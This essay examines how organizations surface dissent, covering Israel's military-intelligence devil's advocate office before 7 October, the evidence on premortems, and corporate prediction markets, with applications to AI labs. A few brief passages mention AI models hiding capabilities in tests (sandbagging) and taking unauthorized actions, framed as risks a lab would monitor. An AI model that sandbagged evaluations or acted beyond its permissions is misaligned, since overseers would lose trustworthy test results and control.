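By 2023, Aman's prevailing view was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, did not want a war. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the army's own investigation traced this misunderstanding back decades. Officers believed that the fighting of May 2021 had deterred Hamas and that the group was now concentrating on living conditions in Gaza. They also assumed that Israeli surveillance would warn them in time if they were wrong. Since 2022, Aman had held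 an up-to-date copy of Jericho's Walls, the Israeli name for a Hamas plan for a large ground attack, but the army did not adopt it as a planning scenario.

Aharon Haliva, who succeeded Hayman as head of Aman, valued organized dissent enough to write the introduction to *The Devil's Advocate* and give its authors a prize for creative thinking. According to Bar-Joseph, he also predicted publicly in September 2022 that Gaza would stay quiet for at least five years.

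The public knows of the office's own warnings mainly from a letter that its unnamed head wrote on 3 December, eight weeks after the attack. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report about the letter from the television station Channel 12. JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct. 7 of Hamas plan* and Israel National News describe other documents from September, also relaying Israeli media reports.

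| September 2023 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12th | Hamas rehearsed its whole attack plan, three months earlier in the year than usual | Kuperwasser's later essay |
| 19th | The army's Gaza Division circulated a memo about a mass raid in which Hamas would take at least 200 hostages | Media reports on the memo, relayed by JNS |
| 21st | The head of the office sent out a paper arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation | The officer's letter |
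| About the 23rd | The Mossad wrote that Hamas's leaders in Gaza did not seek a military confrontation | Channel 12's quotations from the paper, relayed by Israel National News |
| About the 23rd | The head of Southern Command asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas | Kuperwasser's later essay, citing published accounts |
| 26th | The head of the office sent a second paper and made the same case at Aman's annual assessment session | The officer's letter |
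| 27th | The officer repeated it at a weekly discussion before the head of Aman | The officer's letter |

The officer argued on strategic grounds that Hamas had reason to act soon, because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery. According to the letter, both papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. The letter's author had a reputation to defend, but the dates and recipients are specific enough for an inquiry to check.

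Two later accounts fit poorly with the letter, and neither mentions it. Bar-Joseph writes that nobody of middle or senior rank is known to have disputed that Hamas was deterred. Kuperwasser writes that it isn't known whether the office dissented about Gaza, and that if it did, it influenced no one. So it is probable, but not established, that the office objected before the attack.

The official investigations do not settle the matter. Bar-Joseph quotes the army's conclusion that its research culture had lacked "criticism, doubt and argument". If the officer's letter is accurate, Aman's leaders heard the opposing case in person at least twice, and no real argument followed. All Israel News reports that an expert committee led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, later faulted the army's investigations for ignoring flaws in organizational culture and how critical information had failed to reach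 the top.

### Whether readers discounted the office

In a later essay, Kuperwasser writes that the office lost influence over the years mainly because people recognized that its staff did not necessarily hold the contrary views they presented. His explanation matches the laboratory findings on role-played dissent. A general who received the 21 September paper could reasonably have supposed that its author would have argued the opposite if Aman had been predicting war.

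This is the judgment of an experienced insider, but he identifies no reader who dismissed the September papers for that reason. It also differs from his 2007 account, in which colleagues took the office seriously. The office's standing may have fallen since, or he may have been generous in the earlier account, which he wrote soon after leaving Aman.

The handling of Southern Command's request does suggest that the devil's advocate office had low standing. A general had asked for a second opinion on an assessment. Aman gave the review to the head of the research division's Palestinian desk, which was responsible for the original assessment, rather than to the devil's advocate office. The desk head concluded that the assessment should stay as it was.

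However, warnings from people who were not assigned to dissent were no more effective. About two months before the attack, an intelligence officer in the Gaza Division warned that Hamas's training resembled Jericho's Walls. According to Bar-Joseph, the division's chief intelligence officer did not take the idea of a broad attack seriously and did not raise it when the chief of staff visited. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, and soldiers who watched the border also gave warnings. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) counts the treatment of dissenters among the causes of the failure.

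Most of these people were junior, and their messages did not get far. Kuperwasser was neither junior nor playing a role. In June 2023, long after leaving Aman, he published a paper urging Israel to demilitarize Gaza despite the heavy cost. He took this message to decision-makers, who told him that every professional body was convinced Hamas was deterred. The office may have been easier to ignore because its staff were playing a role, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because sincere warnings also failed.

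### Whether the office shared the assumption

The office may also have missed the most important threat, a mass ground invasion. Its head reportedly argued that Hamas wanted a confrontation, contradicting military intelligence's prevailing view. But nothing in the Times of Israel account suggests that the officer predicted such an invasion, cited Jericho's Walls or doubted that surveillance would give warning. Intelligence sources in the army told The Jerusalem Post that the primary failure, shared by the whole security establishment and the government, was never considering a mass invasion. A commander who accepted the office's argument might have prepared for rocket fire rather than an invasion.

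This inference rests on a press summary of a letter, and the papers themselves may have gone further. But even a vague warning could have been enough. Bar-Joseph points to September 1973, when the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, heard that Syrian forces threatened Israeli communities on the Golan Heights. Dayan did not know war was coming, but he said losing two or three of those communities would be a catastrophe, and the army began to send reinforcements. When Syria attacked, Israel had 188 tanks there instead of the usual 77.

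In 2023, some officers thought Hamas capable of attacking one or two communities, but the army kept few troops near Gaza and had moved some to the West Bank. Acting on the office's warning would have meant taking soldiers from another front to meet a threat that most experts thought unlikely. So even if the office had been right about Hamas's intentions and the army had believed it, the deployment might not have changed.

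The evidence partly supports both explanations. The reported warning was too general to point to an invasion, and it came from an office whose contrary views had little influence. The September papers and the minutes of the two meetings would show which mattered more.

### Judging a contrarian office by its failures

Outsiders mostly hear about an office like this after a disaster. If one of its papers persuades analysts to soften a mistaken estimate, the public never learns of the mistake. If its warning leads the army to reinforce a border and the enemy calls off an attack, the warning looks like a false alarm.

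In the spring of 1973, Mossad sources reported that Egypt and Syria would attack in mid-May. The reports were accurate at the time, but Syria then asked for a delay. Bar-Joseph writes that the lack of an attack in May strengthened Aman's belief that Egypt would not fight.

It is just as easy to give the office too much credit. People whose job is to contradict every assessment will be right whenever the assessment is wrong. Suppose they write 20 opposing papers a year and the analysts are right 19 times out of 20. The office will have one success a year without any special insight, and a reader who believes every paper will be misled 19 times. Judging the office fairly would require looking at all of its papers, including those about threats that came to nothing. The same would be true of an internal review team at an AI lab.

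Sternberg and colleagues ask whether counting the office's hits and misses overlooks its real purpose. According to the INSS review, they conclude that the office succeeds when it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence. By this standard, its record in 2023 looks worse than it does on a count of hits and misses. The office reportedly forecast a confrontation, which did occur, but the army found that there had been no real argument.

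The paper also treats the office's survival for five decades as a sign that it is needed. But organizations can keep a ritual for that long too, and Bar-Joseph thinks the legacy of 1973 was mostly ceremonial. The case shows that a permanent office with direct access to the top is not enough to prevent a disastrous consensus, though the office may still have helped, since nobody knows how many more mistakes Aman would have made without it.

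### Access, rank and a duty to reply

Access to raw reports seems to matter as much as access to finished assessments. On 19 September, a Gaza Division memo described how Hamas might attack, and two days later the devil's advocate explained why it might want to. Someone with both documents could have made a much stronger case, but there is no evidence that the office had seen the memo. According to Kuperwasser, even the head of the research division did not know about the Jericho's Walls plan, so staff who read only that division's assessments would probably not have learned of it.

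Rank gave the office an audience but did not make it independent, because it relies on the trust of the head of Aman, who is also responsible for the assessments it criticizes. Sternberg and colleagues raise the possibility of moving the office to the national level and establishing it in law. That would protect it from an unsympathetic head of Aman but take its staff further from the analysts' daily work.

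No published account mentions a reply to the September papers. The "different opinion" memo comes closer to requiring one. Kuperwasser writes that if the non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 had used it, the warning would have reached senior officers, who would have had to address it. But nobody submitted such a memo before the attack. If the research division had been required to answer the devil's advocate in writing, it would at least have had to explain why it rejected the argument, and later inquiries would have had a record of its reasons.

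Such a reply would be more useful if it included a probability. Kuperwasser gives an example from the night before the attack, when Israeli intelligence was receiving worrying signs from Gaza. Suppose analysts had put the chance that Hamas was planning a limited ground attack at 30 percent, and the chance that such an attack was imminent, if planned, at 30 percent. The overall chance of an imminent attack would then have been 9 percent, which he thinks was high enough to require extensive preparations. A dissenter could have made the case for those preparations without convincing anyone that an attack was likely.

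## Premortems: imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, everyone who works on a plan imagines that it has failed and explains why. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, devised the method. Israel's devil's advocate office, by contrast, leaves disagreement to a few people, and their colleagues can discount what they write.

### The procedure

NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout that the US National Weather Service based on Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, sets out these steps:

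1. The team members learn the plan in advance, then meet for about an hour with a few sheets of paper each.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has been a complete and embarrassing disaster. The ball does not show why.
3. Everyone spends three minutes writing down all the reasons they can think of.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, which a facilitator writes on a whiteboard. They keep going around the room until nobody has any left.
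5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and schedules another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team takes out the list and checks whether any of the problems is starting to appear.

In Klein's later version for managers, which Collins summarizes in *The premortem*, the project manager reads out the first reason. This could easily set the tone for everyone else, but by then the others have already written their own lists. Writing answers down also made Asch's subjects less likely to conform. A premortem is less private, because people still have to read their reasons aloud and can skip one if they lose their nerve.

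### How it differs from asking what could go wrong

Many managers already end a briefing by asking whether anyone sees a problem. According to the NWS handout, Klein objects that people answering this question still assume the plan will work, which limits the problems they think of. A premortem removes that assumption by telling them that the plan has failed.

A team is usually most harmonious when a project begins, and McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* observes that raising problems then can seem disloyal. But once the leader has asked the team to imagine that the project has failed and explain why, a person who names a cause is only doing what the leader asked.

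McDermott (2023) describes how Klein demonstrated this in a class the year before. He gave the participants time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments about the plan, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but said nothing, and did not realize that the request was part of the lesson.

Collins retells one of Klein's examples, from a military project to write algorithms for people planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then said the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that would solve the problem, but they had been reluctant to mention it.

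People in a premortem imagine that the plan has failed, but the reasons they write down may be things they really fear. That should make their reasons harder to dismiss than a devil's advocate's arguments. Still, colleagues can't be sure which reasons a person believes and which they wrote just to fill the three minutes.

### A premortem on a lab's strategy

Suppose an AI lab runs a premortem on its whole strategy. The facilitator says, "It is 2029 and our plan to lead safely has failed." Four employees might write the following.

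| Written cause | Change to the plan | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| "Every time we launched a model, our rivals rushed theirs out. We made the race faster." | Hold back a new model until a rival sells one that is about as capable | Rivals test their models for less time after each of the lab's launches |
| "Our models hid what they could do in tests, and we believed the scores." | Stop treating a low score as sufficient grounds for release | A model does much better at a task in ordinary use than it did in testing |
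| "We had promised so much money for computing that we couldn't afford a six-month delay." | Sign only contracts that the lab could still pay for after such a delay | The budget balances only if the next model ships on time |
| "The people who doubted the plan left, and we took the silence for agreement." | Have a board member interview everyone who resigns | Months of strategy meetings pass without an objection |

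Only the second cause concerns a model's behavior. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many leading AI companies' safety frameworks focus mostly on what models can do, such as helping to make weapons or improving AI, and on tendencies such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A lab that relied on such a framework could easily overlook the other three causes, which concern its finances, its staff and its effect on rivals.

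The first cause also challenges the house view. An employee who thinks the lab should stop building frontier models can write it down without seeming disloyal, but the next step is to repair the plan, and this employee thinks the plan is beyond repair. Koller and Lovallo, who write about corporate decisions, explicitly limit the premortem to reducing risks after a team has decided to go ahead, without reopening the decision. They think this makes people feel safe enough to talk, which is plausible, but it also gives the team no way to act on the most serious objection. A lab could get around this by also asking, at the end, which of the causes would make it abandon the plan if it thought that cause likely.

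### The 30 percent claim

Advocates of premortems often say that the technique improves foresight by 30 percent. The number comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who compared people imagining that an event had certainly happened with people considering that it might happen. Collins reports that the first group gave about 30 percent more reasons for the event. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

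Klein described the result differently in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, writing that imagining the event had already occurred improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. The word "correctly" turns a finding about quantity into one about accuracy. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, from the Alliance for Decision Education, later changed the claim further by saying that people who imagine an event has already occurred have a 30 percent chance of correctly identifying future outcomes.

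A 30 percent increase would take a team from ten reasons for failure to 13. The extra three might include the one that would have made the project fail, or they might all be far-fetched. The 1989 experiment therefore supports the claim that people list more reasons, but not that they predict the future better.

Even the increase in the number of reasons depends on what the premortem is compared with. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared premortems with asking people to imagine the worst case. When 72 people judged their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The two methods also led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team might learn something from using both.

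The best evidence on quality comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project, which was to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used.

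The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and they suggested better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against serious problems the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams found more of these too. This check measures foresight much more directly than counting reasons does, although there were only about 20 teams and none of them had to carry out the plan.

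### Lower confidence

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem against other ways of criticizing a plan. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, confidence in the plan fell about twice as far among students who did a premortem as among those who listed pros and cons or only cons.

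The students then thought of solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. That is reasonable if the solutions were good, but a team could also leave a premortem feeling that it has dealt with problems it has only written down.

A smaller 2020 study, *Premortem* by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, found a similar result. In it, 53 students considered an email telling them to change their university password within five days because of a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024). The difference in how well students thought they understood the plan was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

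In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues expected groups to lose more confidence than individuals working alone, but found no significant difference. They take this as a sign that working in a group did no harm, but an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. If premortems work as well when people do them alone, a company could collect them privately and avoid the awkward step of reading them aloud.

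The largest set of studies is also the most critical of premortems. Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer summarized it in a 2021 poster, *Problems with Premortems*. They ran three preregistered studies, in which 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves a health goal, and a pilot study in which 85 people solved anagrams. Each study compared people who did a premortem with others who imagined success, imagined an outcome that could be good or bad, or did no exercise, though not every study included all of these groups.

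Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. They also made people more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. People who had done a premortem were no more likely to take steps such as doing more research or revising a prediction.

These participants were individuals thinking about their own predictions and goals, so the result may not carry over to teams. If it does, it is a particular problem for an AI lab, because employees explaining why their plan failed might mostly write about reckless rivals and slow governments. That list would strengthen the belief that a careful lab has to stay ahead. It might help to add a step from the class McDermott attended, where participants listed the causes and then spent two minutes writing down what each of them could do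 about the problems.

Lowering people's confidence is an improvement only when they were overconfident. If a plan has a 60 percent chance of success and its team believes the chance is 80 percent, losing 20 points makes the team more accurate. The same drop would make a team that already believed 60 percent less accurate. There may also be simpler ways to correct overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, found that two minutes of training reduced it significantly.

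### Better results

Few researchers have checked whether plans go better after a premortem. *Premortem light* (2016) describes a field study that did, with army cadets at Michigan Technological University. Small teams completed six unfamiliar physical challenges. They used a short premortem for half the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, they made significantly fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and they took no longer overall. The number of cadets was 48 in the first report and 52 in the final one.

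The cadets carried out their plans almost immediately and could see their mistakes, whereas a lab's strategy runs for years, and the people who carry it out are not always the ones who wrote it.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten video game teams, with 68 members, that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, the teams found 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. One of the main dangers they identified was that the game was too complicated, with too many levels, for example. Surprisingly few teams scaled back the design, though they had often suggested a solution. Making the game smaller meant giving up something they wanted. An AI lab would face the same difficulty if its premortem showed that it was releasing models too quickly.

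The evidence from organizations that use premortems consists mostly of counts. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 review by contractors to the US Department of Energy, covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site over almost eight years. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, in sessions of about three hours. Of the 425 risks in the official registers of the projects studied, 74 percent came from the premortem and the rest from a later review.

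EFCOG concludes that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other methods. But the premortem always came first, so it could find the obvious risks before the other methods did. About 40 percent of the risks it found were rated low, and the review does not compare the projects' outcomes with those of similar projects that had no premortem.

A small group of researchers also produced much of the experimental evidence. Klein helped to run the 2010 test of his own method, and Veinott worked on that study, the password experiments and the study of game developers. Their results may still be right, but a large trial by people with no connection to the method would be more convincing. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) reports a newer experiment in which 119 teams of three solved puzzles. It found promising results for "event previews", in which a team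 pictures the result it wants and discusses what could help or hinder it. Event previews focus more on success than premortems do, so this experiment is not an independent test of the premortem.

### Weakened versions

Klein himself thinks people often misuse the technique. In 2019 he wrote a paper about investment firms, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, both former investors who had taught finance. *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a Capital Allocators podcast episode with all three, describes the paper as a detailed look at how to do a premortem properly.

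Klein's original instructions suggest how a premortem can lose its force. Most simply, a team can ask what might go wrong and call that a premortem. Leaders can also hint that they don't want to hear about any problem serious enough to stop the project. According to the NWS handout, this often happens in ordinary problem analysis, where the planners don't want to find such a problem either.

EFCOG advises holding the premortem early, when people feel less guilty about naming a risk that might sound like criticism of a colleague. The Alliance for Decision Education warns that a team facing a deadline is more likely to avoid hard truths. A premortem held a week before a model's release would probably produce only small fixes.

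### Use on strategy and at AI labs

Most published examples concern projects with a clear end, such as a piece of software. The closest precedent for a premortem on a lab's strategy comes from the Pentagon. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, write that they used the technique many times on defense strategies and plans. Jim Miller led an outside red team that reviewed about two dozen military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007, and he and Rosenblum say the team learned something new from every premortem. Both are enthusiasts for the technique, and they do not say how often a strategy changed as a result.

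Miller and Rosenblum also warn that opponents inside the government could use the list of problems to attack the strategy, that someone could leak the list to the press or Congress, and that some participants might use the exercise to weaken or delay the plan. They therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

A lab has similar reasons for secrecy. A document in which employees imagine how their company caused a catastrophe would interest journalists, rivals and anyone suing the company. It is unclear whether any labs run premortems on their strategies, since they could do so without telling anyone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that structured techniques for analyzing future risks, such as scenario analysis, are common in fields like nuclear safety but "not yet widely used" in AI risk assessment.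 It does not mention premortems.

Keeping no record of a premortem makes it easier to be candid, but it prevents the team from returning to the list later, which is Klein's last step. It also lets managers forget inconvenient warnings. A lab could keep the imagined causes of failure confidential and still give its board the warning signs, with the name of the person responsible for watching each one.

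## Anonymous forecasting inside companies: the markets at Google and Ford

A premortem gives a team reasons why its plan might fail, but not the odds, which an internal prediction market supplies. Employees bet on questions about the company, mostly with play money, and the price of a bet shows how likely they think an outcome is. Their colleagues see the price but not who placed the bets, and usually not the reasons behind them.

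### One contract

Suppose a company offers its staff a contract that pays 1 point if a new product ships by 30 September and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of shipping on time is p, the contract is worth p points on average, so people read its price as a probability, as Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) explain in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*. A price of 0.40 means that the traders collectively put the chance at about 40 percent.

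Suppose the official launch date is still 30 September and the contract trades at 0.70. A junior tester who has seen the list of unfixed bugs thinks the chance of meeting it is only 40 percent. Saying so in a meeting would mean contradicting the head of the project, but the tester can sell contracts until the price falls to 0.40. The head of the project will see the new price but not who moved it.

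Many companies have employees trade with a computer program that always quotes a price and adjusts it as people buy and sell. One common rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, pays traders according to how much they improve the forecast. In one version, a trader gains or loses 100 times the natural logarithm of the actual outcome's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose an employee moves the price of "on time" from 0.70 to 0.40, which raises the probability that the product will be late from 0.30 to 0.60. If it is late, the employee wins 100 × ln(0.60/0.30), or about 69 points.

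| Price after the tester's trades | Product ships on time | Product is late | Average result if the true chance is 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −34 | +51 | +17 |
| 0.40 | −56 | +69 | +19 |
| 0.30 | −85 | +85 | +17 |

The tester does best on average by moving the price to 0.40, the honest estimate. Exaggerating the doubt or softening it both cost points.

Bo Cowgill, who helped create Google's first market, said that in such a market "nobody has any incentive to kiss up", according to IT Business' *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*. Google's traders were anonymous to each other, but Cowgill and his fellow researchers could identify them and knew where their desks were. A lab that wanted candid bets about its own safety would have to decide who could see records that identify traders.

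### Three companies and their experts

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) is the main study of these markets. It covers Google, Ford and a company it calls Firm X. A 2013 draft of the paper identifies Firm X as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials. The figures below come from the draft.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
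| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 invited employees |
| Main questions | Company goals, such as launch dates and numbers of users | Weekly sales of six models, and the appeal of new car features | Economic figures, commodity prices and politics |
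| Number of questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Number of traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Reduction in error compared with experts | 27 percent | 26 percent | 8 to 9 percent |

The last row uses mean squared error, which squares the gap between each forecast and the result, so a large miss counts for much more than a small one. The prizes were modest. Google raffled off $10,000 each quarter, Ford gave several $100 gift certificates, and Koch's only reward was publicity for its best traders.

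Ford provides the toughest comparison, because the company has long employed specialists to forecast sales, and most of the traders could not see the official forecasts. But the Ford comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and the difference in accuracy is not statistically significant (p = 0.104, above the usual cutoff of 0.05). The results at Google and Koch are much stronger statistically, but the markets there were compared with forecasts that were easier to beat. At Google, for example, a product manager divided the possible numbers of Gmail users into five equally likely ranges, perhaps without much effort, and the researchers worked out a forecast from those ranges.

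Earlier trials at other companies had similar results. Hewlett-Packard's markets in the late 1990s beat the company's own sales forecasts in six of eight cases, one of its scientists told BusinessWeek (2006). Yagudin and colleagues recount that traders at Siemens predicted a software project would miss its deadline, while the firm's planning tools suggested the project could meet it.

Ford's market on car features did badly. Traders predicted whether each feature would reach a set level of interest in a focus group. Features that divided the staff traded at middling prices, but apparently none of them reached the required level. The data cover only the first 15 days, so the traders had little time to learn. Ford nevertheless announced in 2011 that trading in its features market had led it to drop an in-car vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier.

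### Optimism about deadlines

Even when trading anonymously, Google's staff overpaid for contracts on outcomes that would be good for the company. The bias came mainly from questions about whether projects would finish on time, where the "on time" contract was overpriced by about 24 percentage points, other things being equal. Traders showed no clear optimism about product quality or demand, and were somewhat too pessimistic about outside events. The tester's contract is of the kind that Google's staff priced least accurately, so if it traded at 0.40, the real chance of shipping on time might have been lower.

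Part of the optimism may have been tactical, since people working on a project have a reason to make it look healthy. Team members and their friends did make more of the optimistic bets. But the bias also rose and fell with Google's share price, which suggests that employees' mood changed too. When the shares rose 2 percent, prediction-market prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher, while share-price movements two days earlier had no effect. If employees had been reacting to being richer, the effect should have lasted longer. An AI lab that had recently sold shares to the public would do well not to rely on a single day's prediction-market prices.

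The optimism largely disappeared by the end of the Google sample. Experienced traders bet against it and earned more, and people who did badly tended to stop trading. New employees, most of them straight from university, were especially optimistic. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they had not yet learned that deadlines at Google were often goals rather than forecasts.

Staff also influenced each other. Google (2008) reported that the best predictor of an employee's trades was the trades of the people sitting nearby, and that the resemblance began soon after someone moved desks. According to IT Business, colleagues on the same project who sat apart did not trade alike. Neighbors may have been sharing useful information, but a price based on 200 traders may still reflect far fewer than 200 independent judgments, even when trading is anonymous.

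### Why accurate markets disappeared

Information Transfer Economics (2015) recounts that when an economics blogger said the study showed that corporate markets work well, Hanson replied that this depended on the meaning of "worked", since the companies had discontinued them. Yagudin and colleagues reviewed the record for a lending company and advised it against starting a market. They were much more confident that companies fail to adopt these markets than about why. They are professional forecasters, and the alternatives they list include their own services.

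Low participation is one possible cause. Only 36 percent of the people who traded at Google in one quarter traded again in the next. But a company does not need many traders, since Koch's market was the best calibrated of the three with just 57, nearly all of whom kept trading.

Awkward software may have put some people off. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) describes replacing a text-based exchange with simple sliders that required no sign-in. Yet in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (2007), a response to Berg's talk, Hanson was struck that interest in the markets was still low even though they were a "big win" for scheduling. He suggested that people promise early completion dates because bosses like to hear them and take them as a sign of ability. If so, neither the people making the promises nor their bosses would welcome an accurate forecast.

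A more general problem is that nobody had to act on the forecasts. Google's first market wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Google employees started a second one in 2020. By the end of 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions, and the results were fairly well calibrated, according to Schwarz and Taylor's *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (2021). That article promoted Google's cloud services, but Dan Schwarz, who created the second market, has since been frank about its limits. In the Hacker News discussion *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*, he wrote that acting on forecasts of internal progress requires understanding the "moral mazes that managers face".

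Schwarz later worked for Metaculus, a public forecasting site that does not use betting. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), he writes that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but that they have had minimal effect on institutions. Most of those forecasts did not embarrass any managers, so hostile managers cannot be the only reason good forecasts go unused.

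Some managers were hostile, though. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted an internal market after traders forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they could not name, became a well-known debacle. They suggest that executives may not want an early measure of a project's quality when they expect it to disappoint, or may already know about the problems and want to keep them from the rest of the staff. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes a video game company where more senior employees made worse forecasts. The chief executive of the firm that supplied its market joked that the story might "undermine the credibility of their awesome management", and the company asked to remain anonymous.

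Leaders can also object to prediction markets on principle. In *Grounded Visionaries*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson recalls someone who approved of them at hedge funds but thought software visionaries shouldn't be held to the conventional wisdom of a crowd. The founders of an AI lab could easily feel the same way.

The four closures are the most direct evidence on whether these markets survive when disagreement causes trouble, but they are anecdotes. The researchers don't count the companies that received equally bad news and kept their markets open. Google kept its market open after such news at least once. It had failed for six straight quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders bet heavily that it would fail again. An executive told a company meeting, to laughter, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans for the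 job and filled it that quarter.

A dissenter should want that result, but everyone who had bet against the hire lost. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that well-informed people might learn to avoid such questions. An engineer who correctly bets that a model will fail a safety test loses points if the bet persuades the company to fix the model.

The lack of any use for the forecasts fits the most cases, and managers' discomfort fits the closures that followed bad news. Low participation and clumsy software don't explain the record well. A company could give the forecasts a use by deciding in advance how it will respond to particular prices. For example, if the "on time" contract stays below 0.50 for two weeks, the head of the project could be required to give the staff a written explanation. An executive could still close the market, but the reason for closing it would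 be harder to hide.

### Bets on catastrophe

A market cannot handle the question that matters most at an AI lab, which is whether AI will kill everyone. If a contract paid 1 point in the event that AI killed everyone by 2035, its buyers could never collect, because they would be dead. An employee who thinks the chance is 20 percent has no financial reason to buy the contract even at 0.01, while someone who sells it keeps the money in every future where money is of any use. The price would therefore stay near zero whatever the staff believed, and a careless reader could mistake it for confidence that the risk is low.

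Lesser disasters cause a milder version of the problem. Let c be the value of a point after the disaster, compared with its value if nothing happens. A trader who puts the chance of disaster at p, and cares only about average winnings, will pay at most

pc / (pc + 1 − p).

When c is 1, this equals p. With a 20 percent chance of a disaster that makes points worth a tenth as much, the trader will pay only 0.024. If the disaster would make points worthless, the trader will pay nothing.

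Two people can get around this by reversing the payments. The optimist gives the pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist pays back $200 in ten years if the catastrophe has not happened. But this is a loan, so its terms also depend on interest rates and on whether the optimist trusts the pessimist to pay. One reason to ask staff directly about a model's risks, as Anthropic has done, is that a survey needs no payout, though it also gives staff no reward for being right.

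### Questions a lab could settle

A lab can still run markets on events that would come before a catastrophe or make one more likely. Yagudin and colleagues advise choosing clearly defined questions that are likely to be settled, and soon. Schwarz and Taylor similarly recommend asking about the next quarter before asking about the next year. The following questions would suit a lab.

| Question | Who could settle it | Main weakness |
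|---|---|---|
| Will anyone outside the lab get past the new model's safeguards within 30 days of its release? | An outside evaluator, using a written definition | People may find a way and keep it secret |
| Will the model take a serious unauthorized action during internal use this quarter? | A security team that does not report to the model's developers | Someone has to decide what counts as serious |
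| Will outside reviewers find a mistake that changes the conclusion of the next risk report? | The reviewers | They may not finish on time |
| Will the next model reach a capability threshold by 30 June? | Whoever runs the test in the lab's own policy | The lab can postpone the test |

Each of these events is narrower than the real worry, and a lab could get through a year without any of them and still be in danger. Definitions also go out of date. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion described a forecasting question that measured the progress of language models by their best score on the Penn Treebank benchmark. Researchers stopped reporting that score, so the question came to measure the benchmark's popularity instead. Schwarz says in *Behind the scenes*, Collier's interview with him, that even the best forecasts about the future of AI have been not much better than chance.

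Conditional contracts would help protect bettors from losing because the company listened to them. A lab could ask, "If we release this model in March, will it cause a serious incident by June?" and return everyone's points if it postpones the release. An engineer who bet on an incident would then lose nothing. But traders have less reason to study a question if they expect the lab to cancel it.

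A publicly traded company also has to worry about inside information. Google ran markets on more than 60 percent of its quarterly goals, but not on those most relevant to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. A listed AI lab might have to exclude the release date of its main model for the same reason. Outside betting sites are another risk, and Asterisk notes that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets.

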